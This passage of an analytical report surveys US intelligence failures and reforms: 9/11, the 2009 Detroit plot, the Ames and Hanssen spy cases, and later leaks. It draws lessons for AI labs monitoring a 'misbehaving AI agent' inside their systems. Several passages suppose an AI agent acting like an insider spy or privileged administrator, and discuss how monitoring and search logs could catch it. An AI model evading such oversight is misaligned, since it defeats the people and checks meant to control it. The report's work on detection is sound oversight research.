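| Reports that nobody connected | 3 | Analysts at the CIA and the counterterrorism center each missed the link |
| Missed chances to collect more | 1 | The NSA did not pursue possible leads |
| Attention elsewhere | 1 | Analysts focused on threats to Americans in Yemen, not on attacks in the United States |

In 2009, some information still didn't reach the people who needed it, but most of the failures involved people who could have found the reports and didn't, or who had them and saw no connection. The committee also found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat, even though Congress had created the counterterrorism center largely for that purpose. The CIA and the center had overlapping duties as a safeguard, but this may have made it easier for each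 to assume that the other was looking, as may have happened with the 50 or 60 readers in 2000.

The comparison with 2001 is weak evidence, since it rests on two cases that became famous because something went wrong. Better sharing may have stopped other plots the public never heard about. Abdulmutallab was also harder to spot than Mihdhar and Hazmi, whom the CIA had followed from one country to another, and the agencies had only five weeks after his father's visit. Even so, it's hard to argue that secrecy rules were the main problem in 2001 when analysts with the necessary access made such similar mistakes eight years later.

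### Signals, noise and hindsight

Some scholars of intelligence think inquiries make failures like these look more avoidable than they were. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked how Japan surprised the United States in December 1941 even though American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, which point to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them.

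In the autumn of 1941, Washington decoded a message in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report where warships lay in Pearl Harbor. Japan was collecting information on ships in other ports too, and most of the evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia, so the request looked less damning then than it does now. The 9/11 Commission quotes Wohlstetter's observation that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Secrecy also did some harm, because Washington let so few people read the decoded messages that the commanders in Hawaii never saw this one.

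Intelligence reporting in 2001 contained a lot of noise. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists. At ten minutes each, 50,000 warnings would take one full-time analyst more than four years to read. The FBI's head of counterterrorism said he wished he had 500 analysts looking at threats from bin Laden instead of two.

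Knowing how an event turned out distorts people's judgment of how predictable it was, even when they try to ignore the outcome. This effect is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that the war had ended in a particular way, then asked everyone how likely each possible outcome had been. People who were given an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone who reads the Phoenix memo today knows about the September 11 attacks, and so is prone to overestimate how clearly the memo pointed to them.

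The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence is usually ambiguous and a reform that guards against one kind of mistake tends to encourage another. If analysts raise the alarm more readily, for instance, they will be wrong more often, and officials will stop listening. Betts also thought that the leaders who receive intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect or analyze it.

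Events in 2001 partly fit this. The president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between January 20 and September 10, and Tenet said "the system was blinking red". But most of the specific threats concerned targets overseas, and nobody had told leaders about Mihdhar and Hazmi, so they had little to act on at home.

In *Good Literature and Bad History* (2006), Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, accused the Commission of using hindsight to tell a neat story that justified reorganizing the agencies, and of playing down intelligence officers' warnings. Pillar had a stake in the dispute because he had been a senior official in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999, and the Commission had singled out a passage, published a few months before the attacks, in which he argued against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism.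 But the Commission called a 1995 intelligence estimate "an excellent summary of the emerging danger", and Clarke admitted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it at once.

The Commission's best answer to the skeptics is that the agencies never really tried the methods they had developed since Pearl Harbor to avoid surprise attacks. Analysts were supposed to imagine how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would precede such an attack, and have people look for them. Nobody at the Counterterrorist Center did this for aircraft used as weapons. If someone had, "suspected extremists learning to fly large jets" would have been an obvious sign to list, and Moussaoui's arrest would have matched it. FAA analysts had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 and judged it unlikely, so the scenario could be imagined beforehand, although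 it is easier to pick out the right one afterwards.

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, argues more broadly in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and FBI failed to adapt after the Cold War, and that their weaknesses were known well before the attacks. By her count, twelve major studies between 1991 and 2001 made 340 recommendations for improving intelligence, and the government fully carried out only 35. She blames the agencies' resistance to change, the lack of political reward for fixing them, and the division of power in Washington.

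The studies are a good reply to the charge of hindsight because they were written before the attacks. They don't prove that their recommendations would have stopped the plot, and many would probably have made no difference. The Detroit case is also a problem for Zegart's argument, because the government had reorganized on a large scale by then and analysts still missed the connection.

Betts and Zegart can each be right about different lapses. Nobody could reasonably have expected the agent in New York to see the September 11 plot in the Phoenix memo. But the CIA needed no such foresight to put Mihdhar and Hazmi on the watchlist in early 2000, because its own instructions required it.

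## Signs of a spy that separate offices held: Ames and Hanssen

A lab with a disloyal employee or a misbehaving AI agent has to search among its own people and systems, which several of its teams already monitor. Spies inside intelligence agencies are a closer precedent for this than the September 11 hijackers, who were outsiders. Aldrich Ames of the CIA spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI did so, with long breaks, from 1979 to 2001. Both worked in counterintelligence, which is supposed to catch spies. In both cases, people in different offices had noticed something wrong years before the arrest.

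### What each office knew about Ames

In 1983 Ames became head of a counterintelligence branch in the CIA's Soviet-East European Division, where he could learn about nearly all the agency's Soviet sources. His supervisor also let him meet Soviet diplomats in Washington to see whether any might spy for the United States. In April 1985, worried about debts from his divorce, Ames used these contacts to offer information to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, for $50,000. That June he carried several pounds of documents out of headquarters in plastic bags and gave the KGB the identities of more than ten important sources. The CIA soon lost almost its entire network in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets executed ten of its members.

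The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes who noticed what over the next nine years.

| Sign | Who knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests of Soviet sources, from 1985 | Soviet-East European Division | Restricted access to new cases and tested communications for leaks |
| Arrests of two FBI sources, 1986 | FBI | Set up a six-person team, which ran out of leads by September 1987 |
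| Meetings with a Soviet diplomat that Ames stopped reporting, 1985–86 | FBI and a CIA office in Washington | The FBI asked for the reports two or three times, but nobody alerted Ames's own supervisors |
| Unreported meetings in Rome, 1986–89 | A subordinate, who had checked the files | Told no senior manager |
| Heavy drinking | Supervisors in Mexico City and Rome | Warned him or suggested counseling, but his next managers didn't hear about it |
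| Lavish spending in Rome | The security officer there, who told the senior CIA officer | Accepted that his wife was rich and put nothing in his file |
| A $540,000 house with no mortgage, 1989 | A colleague, who told the Counterintelligence Center | Gave the case to one investigator, who had other work |
| Three large cash transactions | Treasury Department | Told the CIA in January 1990, after which the inquiry stalled |
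| Coworkers' doubts, 1991 | Office of Security | Saw no counterintelligence concern |
| Suspicious polygraph reactions, 1986 and 1991 | Office of Security's examiners | Passed him both times |

Most of these signs had ordinary explanations. Ames was late with all his paperwork, so missing reports didn't stand out, and several managers said that other officers drank more. The story about his wife's money was more believable than it looks now. In 1988 the CIA had spent a year investigating another employee of the same division who spent far more than they earned, and the money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance.

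The lost sources were harder to explain away, but Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had fired in 1983, had also betrayed sources to the KGB. By mid-1988 the CIA counted 16 lost sources. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have betrayed the other six. Investigators considered bugged communications, careless handling of sources, and the possibility that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The KGB encouraged some of these theories with false leads.

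The division's new restrictions on access seem to have worked, since its newer sources were surviving. Their survival is only weak evidence for compartments, because Ames had left his counterintelligence job for language training in October 1985 and moved to Rome the following summer. The improvement also led some officials to think the problem had gone away.

Few people were looking for a mole full time. In October 1986 the CIA set up a four-person task force, which managers kept small so that a mole was less likely to hear of it. It studied the lost cases but did not draw up a formal list of suspects. One investigator from the Office of Security handled every lead about CIA employees. When he left for a two-month training course in January 1990, just after the Treasury reported Ames's cash transactions, nobody took over his work.

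Secrecy made this worse. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the investigator was essentially self-trained and got little help because the inquiry was compartmented. The CIA Inspector General also thought excessive compartmentation had widened the gap between the agency's counterintelligence and security staff. But the inspector general mainly criticized the CIA for never putting enough people or effort into the search. The agency assigned one overworked man to what its own managers considered a catastrophe, and restrictions on sharing information can't explain that decision.

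### What the polygraph examiners did not know

In December 1990 the Counterintelligence Center asked the Office of Security to investigate Ames's background and give him a polygraph test. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions, on the disputed theory that lying changes them. The Center's memo listed Ames's cash transactions, his house and a new Jaguar.

The background investigation of Ames was thorough. Several coworkers described spending that a government salary could not explain. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. But the investigator's results went to the Office of Security on April 12, 1991, the day Ames took the polygraph, and the examiners did not see them. They had heard of some question about his money, but neither the examiner nor the supervisor recalled seeing the memo or discussing its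 details. The examiners asked only the standard financial questions.

This was partly deliberate, because the Counterintelligence Center wanted the test to look routine so that Ames wouldn't become suspicious. Ames told the examiner that his money came mainly from his mother-in-law. He had prepared a notarized letter describing the house as a gift from her, but nobody asked about it.

The polygraph indicated deception when the examiner asked Ames about hidden contacts with foreigners. Four days later a second examiner repeated the test and passed him. In the file, the first examiner reported being "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". The investigators suspected Ames less because he had passed. They treated the test as independent evidence, although the examiners might have reached a different result if the investigators had shared what they knew. That July a CIA officer in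 Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well off, and by the fall the inquiry was on hold.

Better-informed examiners might still have passed Ames. Both examiners later said the details could have significantly changed their approach, but the Senate committee concluded that the CIA relied too heavily on polygraphs in general. Asking Ames how he had paid for the house and checking his answer might have been more useful. Ames later said that such questions would not have greatly alarmed him, but he is not a reliable witness.

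### Matching deposits with meetings

In April 1991 two CIA officers told the FBI they were going to revive the search. The FBI suggested joining forces and sent two agents to work full time with two CIA officers. The team had much of what an integrator needs, including time and access to both agencies' records.

The team began by listing everyone who could have betrayed the lost sources, which previous searches had never done properly. The list had 198 CIA employees, and the team picked 29 for priority attention. The selection was partly guesswork, and CIA members sometimes went by "some kind of vibes" about a colleague. Ames was on everyone's list, but some people suspected others more.

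Sandra Grimes, a CIA member of the team, then built a detailed chronology of Ames's activities. A computer search in late 1991 found his reports on authorized meetings in 1985 and 1986 with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat who was secretly carrying messages and money between Ames and the KGB. FBI headquarters had no useful records of these meetings, but in 1992 someone checked the FBI's Washington field office files and found many meetings that Ames had never reported.

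The team also wrote to banks and credit card companies. Their replies showed card bills of up to $30,000 a month, about $1 million in wire transfers, and more than $500,000 in cash deposits. In August 1992 the investigators compared the dates of the deposits and the meetings and found that many matched. Grimes and her colleague Jeanne Vertefeuille give three examples in their memoir, *Circle of Treason* (2012).

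| Meeting with Chuvakhin | Cash deposit |
| --- | --- |
| May 17, 1985 | $9,000 on May 18 |
| July 2, 1985 | $5,000 on July 5 |
| July 31, 1985 | $8,500 on July 31 |

A rough calculation shows why this was so incriminating. The FBI eventually identified about 14 meetings over some 14 months, or 425 days. The meeting days and the three days after each cover at most 56 days, or 13% of the period, so a deposit unrelated to the meetings would have about a 13% chance of falling on one of those days. Three such deposits would all do so only about 0.2% of the time. That somewhat overstates the case, because anyone with a long list of deposits can pick out three that match, and the Senate committee says only that "many" did.

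The match between Ames's cash deposits and his meetings with a Soviet diplomat was important because it ruled out the innocent explanations. A rich wife could account for the money, and Ames had permission for the meetings, but neither fact explained why he deposited cash right after lunch with the diplomat. No single office could have noticed the timing from its own records.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that investigators could have made the comparison as early as 1986, and that the CIA already had the legal power to get the bank records in 1989. But before the colleague's tip that year, nobody had a specific reason to look at Ames's finances, so investigators would have had to check everyone with access. If each check took ten working days, a team of four would have needed a little over two years to check all 198 people, much less than the nine years it took to catch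 him.

Even the joint team was slow. It had its list of 29 by August 1991 but did not send the first letters to banks until June 1992. After it matched the deposits and put the signs together, it took months, until January 1993, to brief FBI headquarters, although two of its four members were FBI agents. The CIA's inspector general called the cooperation between the agencies a model, which seems generous given this delay.

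The team also had help from a former Communist intelligence officer, whose information let the FBI focus on Ames in May 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy*. The deposits had already made Ames the leading suspect, but it isn't clear how quickly the FBI would have acted on them alone.

### Scattered warnings about Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in its intelligence division. He gave Moscow some 6,000 pages of documents and 26 computer disks for about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) is the main public account of how the FBI's security failed. It was written by the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, usually called the Webster Commission after its chairman, William Webster. Webster had led the FBI when Hanssen began spying and later led the CIA during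 part of the search for Ames, so he was not a complete outsider.

The FBI had spread its security work across eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices. Many agents did it as a side duty and were eager to get back to criminal cases, which were better for their careers. Several offices handled security violations, but none tracked them all, so the FBI could not identify people who repeatedly broke the rules.

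In 1992 Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer and copied a classified document, supposedly to show that the system was insecure. Later, while he was working at the State Department, someone found a password-breaking program on his computer. He said he had needed it to install a color printer, and the FBI did not discipline him. In 1997 Earl Pitts, another FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, told the FBI that he had heard about Hanssen's hacking, but it didn't follow this up because it already knew about the hacking.

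Other warnings came from outside the office. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, has said that he told a supervisor in 1990 that there was unexplained cash in Hanssen's home and that he feared Hanssen was spying. In 1993 the Russian government complained that a disaffected FBI agent had approached one of its intelligence officers in a garage. The agent was Hanssen, who then followed the FBI's investigation on the bureau's computer system.

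The main problem was that nobody had the job of connecting the warnings. Colleagues who knew about the hacking were free to report it, and some evidently did. But each of Hanssen's explanations was plausible on its own, and no one seems to have asked how likely it was that the same man would need so many.

### The wrong suspect

After Ames's arrest, the FBI knew someone else had been leaking. In 1989 the KGB had warned Felix Bloch, an American diplomat, that the FBI was investigating him for espionage, and Ames had not known about that case. The FBI came to believe the second mole was also at the CIA, and it focused on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked on the Bloch investigation, as its suspect.

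Kelley later described publicly how FBI agents secretly searched his home and found a map of a local park marked with times. They thought it showed where he left packages for the Russians, but it was a record of his jogging. When he passed a polygraph, they took this as a sign of how well trained he was. In 1999 agents directly accused Kelley, who was innocent, and questioned members of his family. The CIA put him on leave for more than a year.

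The FBI identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's file on the mole. The file included a recorded telephone call in which agents expected to hear Kelley's voice but recognized Hanssen's.

In a 2003 review, the Justice Department's inspector general criticized the FBI for holding on to its theory about the CIA and failing to seriously investigate its own employees. Kelley's investigators could search his house, monitor him and read his files, but they interpreted everything they found in light of what they already believed. Passing a polygraph had helped clear Ames, but when Kelley passed one, investigators took it as further evidence of his guilt.

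A small group of integrators that collects many ambiguous signs can build a convincing case against the wrong person, particularly if it excludes its own organization from the search. An AI lab could make the same mistake by blaming a model for a breach that began with the security team's own software. Someone outside the group should therefore be able to see the evidence and argue for another explanation.

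### Access that was too wide

Hanssen got most of the material he sold in his last period of spying from the Automated Case Support system, a database the FBI introduced in 1995 for all its investigations. "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system," he told the commission. Agents could restrict who could read a file, but many didn't know how, or even that they could. Hanssen read about 500 documents that the FBI later decided should have been more restricted, along with many others open to almost everyone.

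The FBI's New York office distrusted the database and generally refused to put its most sensitive intelligence in it. The Washington office sometimes entered such intelligence, and Hanssen seems to have exposed many of its sources. Only two New York sources were in danger, both because other offices had received paper documents about them and entered the information into the database. This comparison is some of the best evidence for narrow access, though the two offices may have differed in other ways.

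The Webster Commission noted that keeping cases out of the database could also harm investigations, since only the few people who knew the information existed could use it. After the September 11 attacks, agents complained that restricted files were slowing their work. In October 2001, within eight months of arresting Hanssen, who had exploited open files, the FBI removed the automatic restrictions from 19 categories of cases, including international terrorism. It gave staff less than a day to ask for exceptions, and its security staff had almost no part in the decision.

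Hanssen's own searches could have exposed him. He looked up his name, his address, the word "espionage" and the places where he left packages, to see whether the FBI suspected him. The system recorded these searches, but hardly anyone reviewed the records. He also found a file on an investigation of another suspected spy, possibly Kelley, and worked out that the FBI had closed the case and might turn its attention to him. This supports the CIA's concern that a mole might find out about an investigation, but it also suggests that an agency can let many people read its files if it checks who is reading what.

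Ames's career shows another danger of broad access. After he returned from Rome in 1989, he offered to set up a group that would review all the CIA's Soviet cases for signs of trouble. His managers apparently did not take up the offer, but they later gave him a job in the Counterintelligence Center that let him identify almost every American double agent. He was good at finding patterns in scattered information and would have looked well qualified as an integrator. If a lab logs its integrators' searches, someone outside the integrator group should review the logs.

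### Whether the agencies carried out the reforms

Both inquiries recommended sharing some information more widely and other information less. After Ames, the Senate committee wanted the CIA to examine everyone with access as soon as it learned of a betrayal, to tell the FBI at once, and to warn managers about employees under suspicion. The committee also wanted stricter compartments and an automated record of what each employee was allowed to see. After Hanssen, the Webster Commission asked for a single Office of Security reporting to the FBI's director, a central database of violations, financial disclosure by employees, and regular checks of computer use.

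Congress required agencies to notify the FBI immediately when they learned of a possible leak to a foreign power. Combest (1995), in *Aldrich Ames Spy Case*, told the House of Representatives that the changes were already having a positive effect. The next big case, that of Harold Nicholson, gives this some support. Nicholson, another CIA officer, began spying for Russia in 1994. He had trouble with a polygraph the following year, and investigators then found that his foreign trips coincided with unexplained deposits. The FBI arrested him in November 1996, after he had spied for about two and a half years, compared with almost nine for Ames.

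The FBI learned much less from Ames. The CIA's inspector general warned in 1994 that Ames could copy secret files onto floppy disks, and Hanssen was still doing this at the FBI in 2000. After Hanssen's arrest, the Department of Justice (2002) announced that the FBI had taken steps to limit access to sensitive information, fix weaknesses in its computers and use polygraphs more widely. But the FBI was judging its own progress, and in 2005 it abandoned the new case system meant to replace its old database. The Justice Department's inspector general found significant progress in a 2007 follow-up review, though the FBI had not fully carried out every recommendation.

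### How far the comparison goes

Ames and Hanssen are famous because the FBI caught them. A more careful spy, who saved the money and filed reports on time, might have left far fewer signs, and nobody knows how many such spies there have been. Information from the Russian side also helped catch both men, so it's hard to say how much the agencies would have achieved by pooling their own records.

The important signs are also easy to pick out afterwards. While the CIA was looking for Ames, it investigated a possible leak from another office. The investigator reviewed 90 employees there and came up with ten suspects, but he complained that there were so many "problem personalities" that no one stood out. If a lab treated every drinker, big spender and late filer as a possible spy, it would accuse many innocent people, and its staff would probably stop reporting anything about one another.

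The comparison is weaker still for an AI agent. It doesn't need to spend the proceeds on a house, as Ames did, and it could do in an afternoon what took him years. But a lab can record nearly everything an agent does on its computers, while the CIA had to reconstruct Ames's lunches from old files. Those records will help only if someone compares them soon enough to stop the agent.

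## Reforms to join up intelligence, and the leaks that followed

After the September 11 attacks, the United States tried most of the remedies an AI lab might now consider. It created a central team to integrate intelligence, posted staff from one agency to another, opened databases, and circulated warnings with the secrets removed. A 2004 law created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the spy agencies, which now number 18. Nobody designed these reforms as an experiment, and much of the evidence about them comes from the agencies themselves.

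### The National Counterterrorism Center

The National Counterterrorism Center, founded in August 2004, is the closest of these reforms to a small group with access across compartments. Its staff come from the CIA, the FBI, the State and Defense Departments and other agencies. They analyze all the government's terrorism intelligence except the purely domestic, and they keep the central database of known and suspected terrorists. The center doesn't direct other agencies' operations, so its analysts have to persuade another agency to act when they see a threat.

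The National Counterterrorism Center's best-known test was the attempted bombing of a Detroit-bound flight in December 2009. Its analysts had access to the relevant intelligence but didn't connect it. The center then made a new team, the Pursuit Group, responsible for following up fragmentary leads. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the group's findings.

The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 tested the reforms again. Russia had warned the FBI about one of the bombers, Tamerlan Tsarnaev, in 2011, and the center's database had an entry on him with his name misspelled. Four inspectors general concluded in 2014 that the agencies had generally shared information properly. But when Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012, an alert went to a customs officer on the FBI's Boston task force, and the FBI agent who had investigated Tsarnaev did not recall hearing about the trip. The information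 seems to have stopped between two people on the same task force.

The inspectors general of the intelligence community, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department interviewed more than 450 people for their *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017). The center had representatives in 11 cities, mostly working from FBI offices. The people they served thought highly of them, but there were too few representatives. The one in Atlanta covered five states and seven FBI field divisions. The one in Miami spent 85 to 90 percent of her time on a single FBI division and had not yet visited Florida's main intelligence-sharing center in Tallahassee.

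Satisfied customers don't prove that the center catches plots, and its budget is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it is worth the money. The sociologist Bridget Nolan, who worked there as a CIA analyst, wrote in a 2013 dissertation that information sharing depended heavily on personal relationships. If so, the center may have helped partly by letting people from different agencies get to know each other.

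### Joint duty postings

Joint duty is meant to create those relationships. An employee works at another agency, usually for at least a year, and generally needs such a posting to reach the senior ranks. Someone who has worked at the FBI should know whom to call there and what its reports tend to leave out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the detailed rules in June 2007, according to its *Electronic Reading Room*.

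Claims that the program works come mainly from ODNI, and no independent study seems to have measured whether people who have served in other agencies notice more. The FBI officers at the CIA before 2001 are a reason for caution, because nobody had put in writing whether they were supposed to keep the FBI informed.

An agency that sends an officer on joint duty loses an experienced person for a year, and the host can end the assignment at any time. In June 2026 Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, sent 45 joint-duty officers back to their home agencies, as Lillis, Cohen and Holmes reported for CNN.

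### Tearline reports

A tearline report has two parts, separated by a line. The upper part has the full intelligence, including how an agency got it. The lower part, the tearline, leaves out the source so that the recipient can pass it to people who aren't cleared for the rest. The full text might describe an intercepted call between two named men, while the tearline might contain only a warning that extremists may be planning to attack trains in a certain city that month.

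The immigration official who asked in July 2001 for a summary to send to field offices wanted something very like a tearline. ODNI issued a directive on tearlines in 2012, but there seems to be no independent evidence on how often tearlines arrive in time or lead anyone to act.

Tearlines take little effort to write, but a reader who doesn't know the source can't judge how reliable it is or tell whether two tearlines from different agencies rely on the same informant. An agency can reduce this problem by stating how confident it is and whether the information is new, which usually reveals nothing sensitive.

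### Finding a record without reading it

Intelligence Community Directive 501, issued in January 2009, separates *discovery* (learning that a record exists) from *retrieval* (getting its contents). An analyst who searches for a name might see that another agency has a report mentioning it, along with a date and a contact, but not the report itself. The analyst then asks the steward, a senior official responsible for that agency's information, for the report.

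The steward weighs the risk of releasing the report, according to Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009). If the steward refuses, the analyst can challenge the decision through the process in ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009).

A searchable index of incidents helps people who would otherwise not know there was anything to ask for. An alignment tester could look up a model and see that the security team had opened a file on it.

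There is little evidence that the directive worked. It was eleven months old when the Detroit bomber boarded his flight, and two of the failures in that case were searches that didn't go far enough. Making information discoverable doesn't help someone who doesn't search for it or who misspells the name.

The government also struggled to apply the idea more widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined a plan for sharing terrorism information across the whole government in *Counterterrorism* (2023). In 2017 the plan still lacked a common policy on discovery and an automated way to decide who could see what. GAO could not tell how much of this work remained in 2022, because nobody had assessed it. These findings don't show how well the spy agencies follow Directive 501 among themselves. The directive was still on ODNI's *Intelligence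 Community Directives* list in 2026.

An index also creates security risks. Its entries can reveal that a secret project exists, and a spy can use it to find out what to steal or, as Hanssen did with the FBI's database, to check whether anyone suspects them.

The agencies also built tools for analysts who didn't know whom to ask. Intellipedia, launched in 2006, is an internal encyclopedia that analysts write and edit together. A-Space, launched in 2008, was a shared workspace where they could discuss unfinished ideas. The agencies mostly published counts of users and pages, which don't show whether the tools helped anyone catch a threat.

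### State fusion centers

Fusion centers are offices, run by states and large cities, where police and other agencies combine information about threats and exchange it with the federal government. They were meant to catch signs that a local officer might notice but federal agencies might miss.

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a harsh report on the fusion centers. Its staff reviewed 13 months of reports that DHS officers had drafted at the centers in 2009 and 2010.

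| What the subcommittee examined | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| 610 draft reports | DHS reviewers canceled 188, or 31% |
| 386 unclassified reports that DHS published | 94, or 24%, had some connection to terrorism |
| Those 94 reports | More than a quarter duplicated a faster FBI channel |
| All the reporting it reviewed | None uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot |
| DHS's estimate of its spending on the centers | Between $289 million and $1.4 billion |

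The width of that last range is itself a finding, because DHS did not know within a billion dollars what it had spent.

One case in the report resembles the invented rogue agent, in that an account was active while its owner was away. In November 2011 the Illinois fusion center reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. The login from Russia was real, but it came from a contractor on holiday there, five months before the pump failed. DHS intelligence staff passed the claim on to other agencies, and investigators soon found no sign of a hack. The center had connected the login to the pump failure, the kind of link reformers wanted, but reached the wrong conclusion because nobody had called the contractor to check.

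DHS objected that the findings were out of date. The subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report and credited fusion centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union. The two committees could both be partly right, since a center can help with an FBI case even if its written reports are poor. But the subcommittee examined documents, so its evidence is stronger than a general statement of praise.

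A further problem, according to a commentator at Lawfare, was that irrelevant reports were "clogging" the system and drawing attention away from useful ones. By 2017, funding was part of the problem. The inspectors general found that unpredictable federal support had led the centers to focus on staying open instead of improving.

### Coordinating bodies that lapsed

Some of the most useful evidence for a lab comes from less famous arrangements, such as the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces. These are squads of investigators from many agencies, each with an executive board where the agencies' managers hear about threats. In the eight places the inspectors general examined, 167 agencies had lent at least one officer to a task force. Of those agencies, 34 had no seat on the board, and 39 percent of the other 133 missed nearly half of the meetings or more. So only about 81 of the 167, roughly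 half, had a manager who attended regularly. The attendance sheets may have omitted some people, but probably not enough to change this finding. Some local officials couldn't attend because they lacked security clearances, while federal ones said they had other work.

Another program gave 12 senior FBI officials the extra title of representative of the director of national intelligence and asked them to bring together the agencies in their region. They got no more staff or money. One covered nine states, and when his coordinator asked participants what they wanted to discuss, she often got no reply. In May 2015 the heads of the FBI and ODNI asked all 12 to study the threat from supporters of Islamic State. Instructions didn't arrive until July, and an ODNI official said that by the time most of the resulting papers came out, the information was no longer valid or helpful. This is fairly good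 evidence that giving officials a new title isn't enough to bring agencies together, and that they need time set aside for the job.

The Justice Department had a committee to coordinate information sharing across the department. It stopped meeting in 2009 because its members thought they had achieved their goal.

Something similar happened to the government-wide plan. GAO had listed terrorism information sharing among the government's high-risk problems since 2005. It removed the issue from the list in February 2017, after agencies had completed 13 of the plan's 16 objectives (GAO, 2017). The program manager, who checked agencies' progress and settled their disputes over access, resigned the same year. The president did not name a successor, and a later change in the law made it unclear who could. When GAO reviewed the plan again, agencies had run several more projects, but no agency had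 assessed whether these advanced the last three objectives. The Justice Department said assessment was ODNI's responsibility, and ODNI had divided the manager's work among several offices, at least one of which did no assessments.

All 16 objectives described systems and policies to put in place, such as common labels for data. Completing them could make it easier to find a warning, but it wouldn't show that anybody had found one.

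### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

ODNI has since shrunk. In 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut nearly half the staff, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. By the time she left in June 2026, she was boasting of a 40 percent cut, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Her temporary successor, Pulte, announced a 30 percent reduction in July without disclosing how many people had lost their jobs (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If that came on top of Gabbard's 40 percent, the office would have about 42 percent of its former staff, but it's unclear what the 30 percent refers to.

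The effect on the National Counterterrorism Center is uncertain. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports that none of the people removed in June were on the center's staff. But *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) cites a Politico report that Pulte had asked for a list of about 300 people there who could be dismissed.

Supporters of the cuts think the office had outgrown its purpose. ODNI's *ICYMI* quotes Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, saying that Congress had meant the office to be "a lean organization". KWBU's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) quotes Steven Cash, who worked at the CIA and DHS and thinks that agencies had made important advances in sharing information and that "all the gains" are now gone. Cash resigned when President Trump returned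 to office and now leads a group of former officials who oppose the president's policies.

Curlee and Feinberg are just as hostile to Gabbard and Pulte, yet even they don't defend ODNI's earlier record. They call its impact modest at best, partly because the director lacks real authority over the agencies. They credit it with slightly better analysis, since agencies now use common terms for likelihood and readers can compare their reports. It is too early to know whether the cuts have caused anyone to miss a warning, and if they have, the public may not hear about it for years.

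### Manning and the shared cables

The reforms also allowed one person to take far more information. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents. The cables came from a database the department had opened to other agencies over the military's secret network, which roughly half a million people could use. The department relied on those agencies to control access and apparently had no way to detect bulk downloads.

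Manning had a legitimate reason to read about Iraq, but not to copy cables from embassies around the world. A limit on downloads, or an alert when someone exceeded it, could have stopped most of the leak while leaving everyone's access in place. Instead, the State Department disconnected the database from the military network, so everyone else who used it there lost access too. The Pentagon disabled copying to discs and drives on most of the network's computers. In October 2011, President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up a program for detecting insider threats.

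### Snowden's administrator access

In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. He had worked as a system administrator, maintaining computers and moving files between them. The House Intelligence Committee later said he took 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes. People also disagree about whether the leak did more harm than good, since it led Congress to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

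Snowden's leak is a weaker argument against sharing than Manning's, because an agency that shared nothing would still need system administrators. His case better illustrates the risk from people who can read the files but whom nobody thinks of as readers. In an AI lab, the engineers who run the servers pose this risk, and increasingly so do the AI agents that help them.

The NSA began requiring two people for some sensitive tasks, and its director said he would replace about 90 percent of its system administrators with automation. In a 2016 audit, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had put some of its new controls in place but had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The audit was the only public evidence besides the NSA's own promises.

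### What Teixeira's supervisors saw

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod. In 2022 and 2023 he posted secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to a chat group on Discord, a service popular with video gamers. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

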